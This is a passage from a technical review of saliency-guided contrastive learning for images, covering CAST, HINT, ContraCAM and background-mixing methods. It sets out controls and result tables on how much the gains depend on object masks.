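The maps' contribution is harder to determine. CAST gained 9.49 points on random backgrounds, but the constrained crops alone account for 8.70 of them, and the crops use the mask, not the network's heatmap. They made the network much less sensitive to a change of background but left the overlap between heatmap and mask unchanged at 0.24. A low overlap is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on the background.

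The penalty helped more when objects appeared on a black background, adding 9.53 points. The blacked-out crops may have contributed, since they add such images to training. The penalty also accounts for most of the gain on VOC detection.

The penalty trains the network to increase overlap, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.41 shows that the training worked and carried over to photographs outside the training set. It does not show that the network now uses the objects, because a network can learn to produce different gradients without changing its outputs, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed for classifiers. The accuracy on altered backgrounds is better evidence that the network uses the objects, because the penalty does not measure that accuracy.

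On images without an object, CAST's accuracy was 0.03 to 0.66 points lower than the original MoCo's, which Selvaraju and colleagues also interpret as a sign that CAST learns fewer background correlations. On two of these three tests, the original MoCo was already close to or below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, so accuracy had little room to fall.

### Human cues and random cues

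A simple control would be to train the same network with the same penalty but the wrong masks, such as masks from other photographs. This would show whether the penalty's effect depends on the content of the masks. Selvaraju and colleagues report no such run, and the supplement to *CASTing Your Model* adds only pseudocode and more example images.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control for HINT, an earlier method by Selvaraju, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. HINT trains a visual question-answering network so that its gradients are largest in the image regions people looked at. The researchers trained HINT with several kinds of cue and tested it on questions whose common answers differ from those in the training data.

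| Cues for HINT | Accuracy on the test questions (%) | Accuracy on the training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Regions people looked at | 48.2 | 73.9 |
| Regions people did not look at | 48.0 | 71.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 |
| Random regions, new in every pass | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Wrong cues worked about as well as right ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT helps by reducing the network's bias toward answers that were common in training. They confirmed this with a penalty that uses no cues and pushes the score of every answer toward zero. Applying it to 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy.

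The human cues did affect the maps. HINT's most sensitive region was among the three most relevant regions more often with human cues than with any other cues, but still for only about 30% of its correct answers. The better-looking maps came with higher accuracy but did not cause it.

The result does not carry over directly to CAST. HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on questions whose common answers had not changed, whereas CAST raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, so forgetting common answers probably doesn't explain CAST's gains. But CAST's penalty could help in other ways that don't depend on the exact mask, such as discouraging the network from relying on one small patch. Masks from other photographs would be a better control than random ones, because they keep the usual size and central position of objects.

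One of CAST's variations suggests that what the mask covers has some effect. When the mask covered only the part of the object that both crops showed, VOC classification fell from 74.0 to 72.0, but ImageNet accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.4%. The mask that did better on VOC included parts of the object that were missing from the other crop and could not have matched anything there.

### Crops around objects

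Mo and colleagues use their ContraCAM heatmaps only to prepare the training images. They train an ordinary MoCo v2 or BYOL network on COCO and draw boxes around the objects ContraCAM finds. They then train a new network from scratch, taking both views of each photograph from inside one randomly chosen box, enlarged by a 20% margin. This makes it less likely that one view of a safari scene shows a giraffe and the other a zebra, which the network would then be trained to treat as the same thing.

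The table gives probe accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Pets (cat and dog photographs). The true boxes are COCO's human annotations.

| Network and crops | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ordinary crops | 77.58 | 53.26 | 22.90 | 59.25 |
| MoCo v2, ContraCAM boxes | 84.10 | 62.72 | 25.46 | 60.97 |
| MoCo v2, true boxes | 84.03 | 62.81 | 22.59 | 57.67 |
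| BYOL, ordinary crops | 76.62 | 51.79 | 21.95 | 60.72 |
| BYOL, ContraCAM boxes | 82.79 | 61.13 | 24.34 | 61.27 |
| BYOL, true boxes | 85.92 | 65.06 | 28.68 | 65.69 |

ContraCAM boxes improved both networks on all four collections. Each figure comes from a single training run, but smaller networks showed the same pattern.

The gain does not reliably measure how well the boxes locate objects, because the true boxes, drawn by people, did not always do best. They did with BYOL, but with MoCo v2 they were no better on the CIFAR datasets and made the network worse than ordinary crops on CUB and Pets. Mo and colleagues explain that people also draw boxes around small, indistinct objects, and that training becomes unstable when MoCo v2 has to tell each one apart from its negatives. BYOL avoids this problem because it has no negatives. ContraCAM usually finds only the one to three most recognisable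 objects, which is partly why its boxes suited MoCo v2.

The crops may also help because they are small, whether or not they contain an object. Cropping to any small window enlarges its contents and makes the two views more alike, so even a randomly placed window in a crowded COCO scene might improve results on CIFAR, where a single object fills the picture. Training with randomly placed boxes of the same sizes would show how much of the 6.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 depends on location.

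In a more specific test, Mo and colleagues gave a classifier one labelled giraffe and one labelled zebra and measured its error. With ordinary crops, the error was 1.9% after 200 rounds of training and 8.5% after 800, fluctuating in between. With ContraCAM boxes, it ended at 1.3%. This agrees with their prediction that ordinary crops gradually blend animals that often appear together, although the test covers only one pair.

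Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Guided Contrastive Learning on Scene Images*, also crop around salient regions, but they compute their maps without a gradient or target score. Their method compares the features at every pair of locations and splits the image into two groups of similar features, foreground and background. It updates the maps during training and gives more weight to crops from brighter regions of the map. After training on COCO, it reached 59.9% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for BYOL and 59.0% for ORL, an earlier method that finds regions from simple image properties.

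In shorter runs, they changed only the source of the boxes and measured classification on VOC. Boxes from simple image properties scored 80.3, boxes from their own maps 83.2 and true boxes 84.7. This method uses BYOL's loss, so the advantage of true boxes agrees with Mo and colleagues' results. Using more crops per photograph had a larger effect than locating objects more accurately, raising the score from 78.7 with one crop to 84.4 with eight.

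### New backgrounds

Mo and colleagues also use ContraCAM to replace backgrounds during training. If $C$ is the map of photograph $x_1$ and $b_2$ a background taken from another photograph, the new image is

$$x_{\text{mix}}=C\odot x_1+(1-C)\odot b_2.$$

A pixel with a map value of 0.8 keeps 80% of its original colour and takes 20% from the new background. To make the background $b_2$, the method finds the largest rectangle outside the objects in the second photograph and tiles it. Two views of a giraffe may then have different backgrounds, so the network can't match them by the savannah grass.

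*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) also changes the negatives. One of its methods gives the positive a different background from the original image and adds a negative that has the original background but not the object. A network that relied on backgrounds would then match the original image to the negative instead of the positive.

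Mo and colleagues trained small MoCo v2 networks on ImageNet-9 and tested probes on the Backgrounds Challenge. They compared their soft mixing with cutting objects out along a hard edge and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They also tried Mixup, which blends two whole images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Both are common methods that use no map.

| Training | Original images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Background only, tiled |
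|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 89.17 | 80.98 | 60.34 | 44.91 |
| With Mixup | 88.51 | 80.85 | 60.68 | 44.41 |
| With CutMix | 88.72 | 81.48 | 59.05 | 47.99 |
| With cut-and-paste, ContraCAM masks | 88.96 | 82.19 | 63.46 | 44.36 |
| With soft background mixing, ContraCAM maps | 90.73 | 84.13 | 66.89 | 41.95 |
| With cut-and-paste, true masks | 89.69 | 84.48 | 71.95 | 40.11 |

On random backgrounds, soft mixing raised accuracy by 6.55 points. Mixup and CutMix, the closest comparisons to a control without a map, changed it by 0.34 and −1.29 points. Mixing images alone is therefore not enough, and the map's information about the object's location must have helped. The two cut-and-paste rows also support this conclusion. They differ mainly in the mask, and accuracy rose by 11.61 points with true masks but by only 3.12 with ContraCAM masks.

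Mo and colleagues used results on the Backgrounds Challenge itself to choose how often to replace the background, so their reported results may slightly overstate the method's benefit. This has little effect on the conclusion, since every frequency they tried improved accuracy on random backgrounds by at least four points.

The map helped less with other changes to the images. On sketches of the same nine classes, Mixup raised accuracy from 46.70% to 51.18%, and background mixing raised it to 52.15%. On images with noise, blur and similar damage, background mixing raised accuracy from 31.82% to 44.39%, but cut-and-paste with true masks lowered it to 31.45%. That gain seems to come from soft blending, because cut-and-paste without it did not help, even with more accurate masks.

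These experiments show that ContraCAM can find objects well enough to be useful in training, but not that the original network relied on those objects. The first row of the table suggests that it often did not. The network's accuracy fell from 80.98% to 60.34% when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. When tiled background covered the object, the network's probe was still correct 44.91% of the time, about four times the rate of guessing.

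The probe uses any feature that helps predict the class, and on ImageNet-9 that includes the background. The ContraCAM maps did not make this dependence obvious because they target the contrastive score rather than the probe's class prediction.
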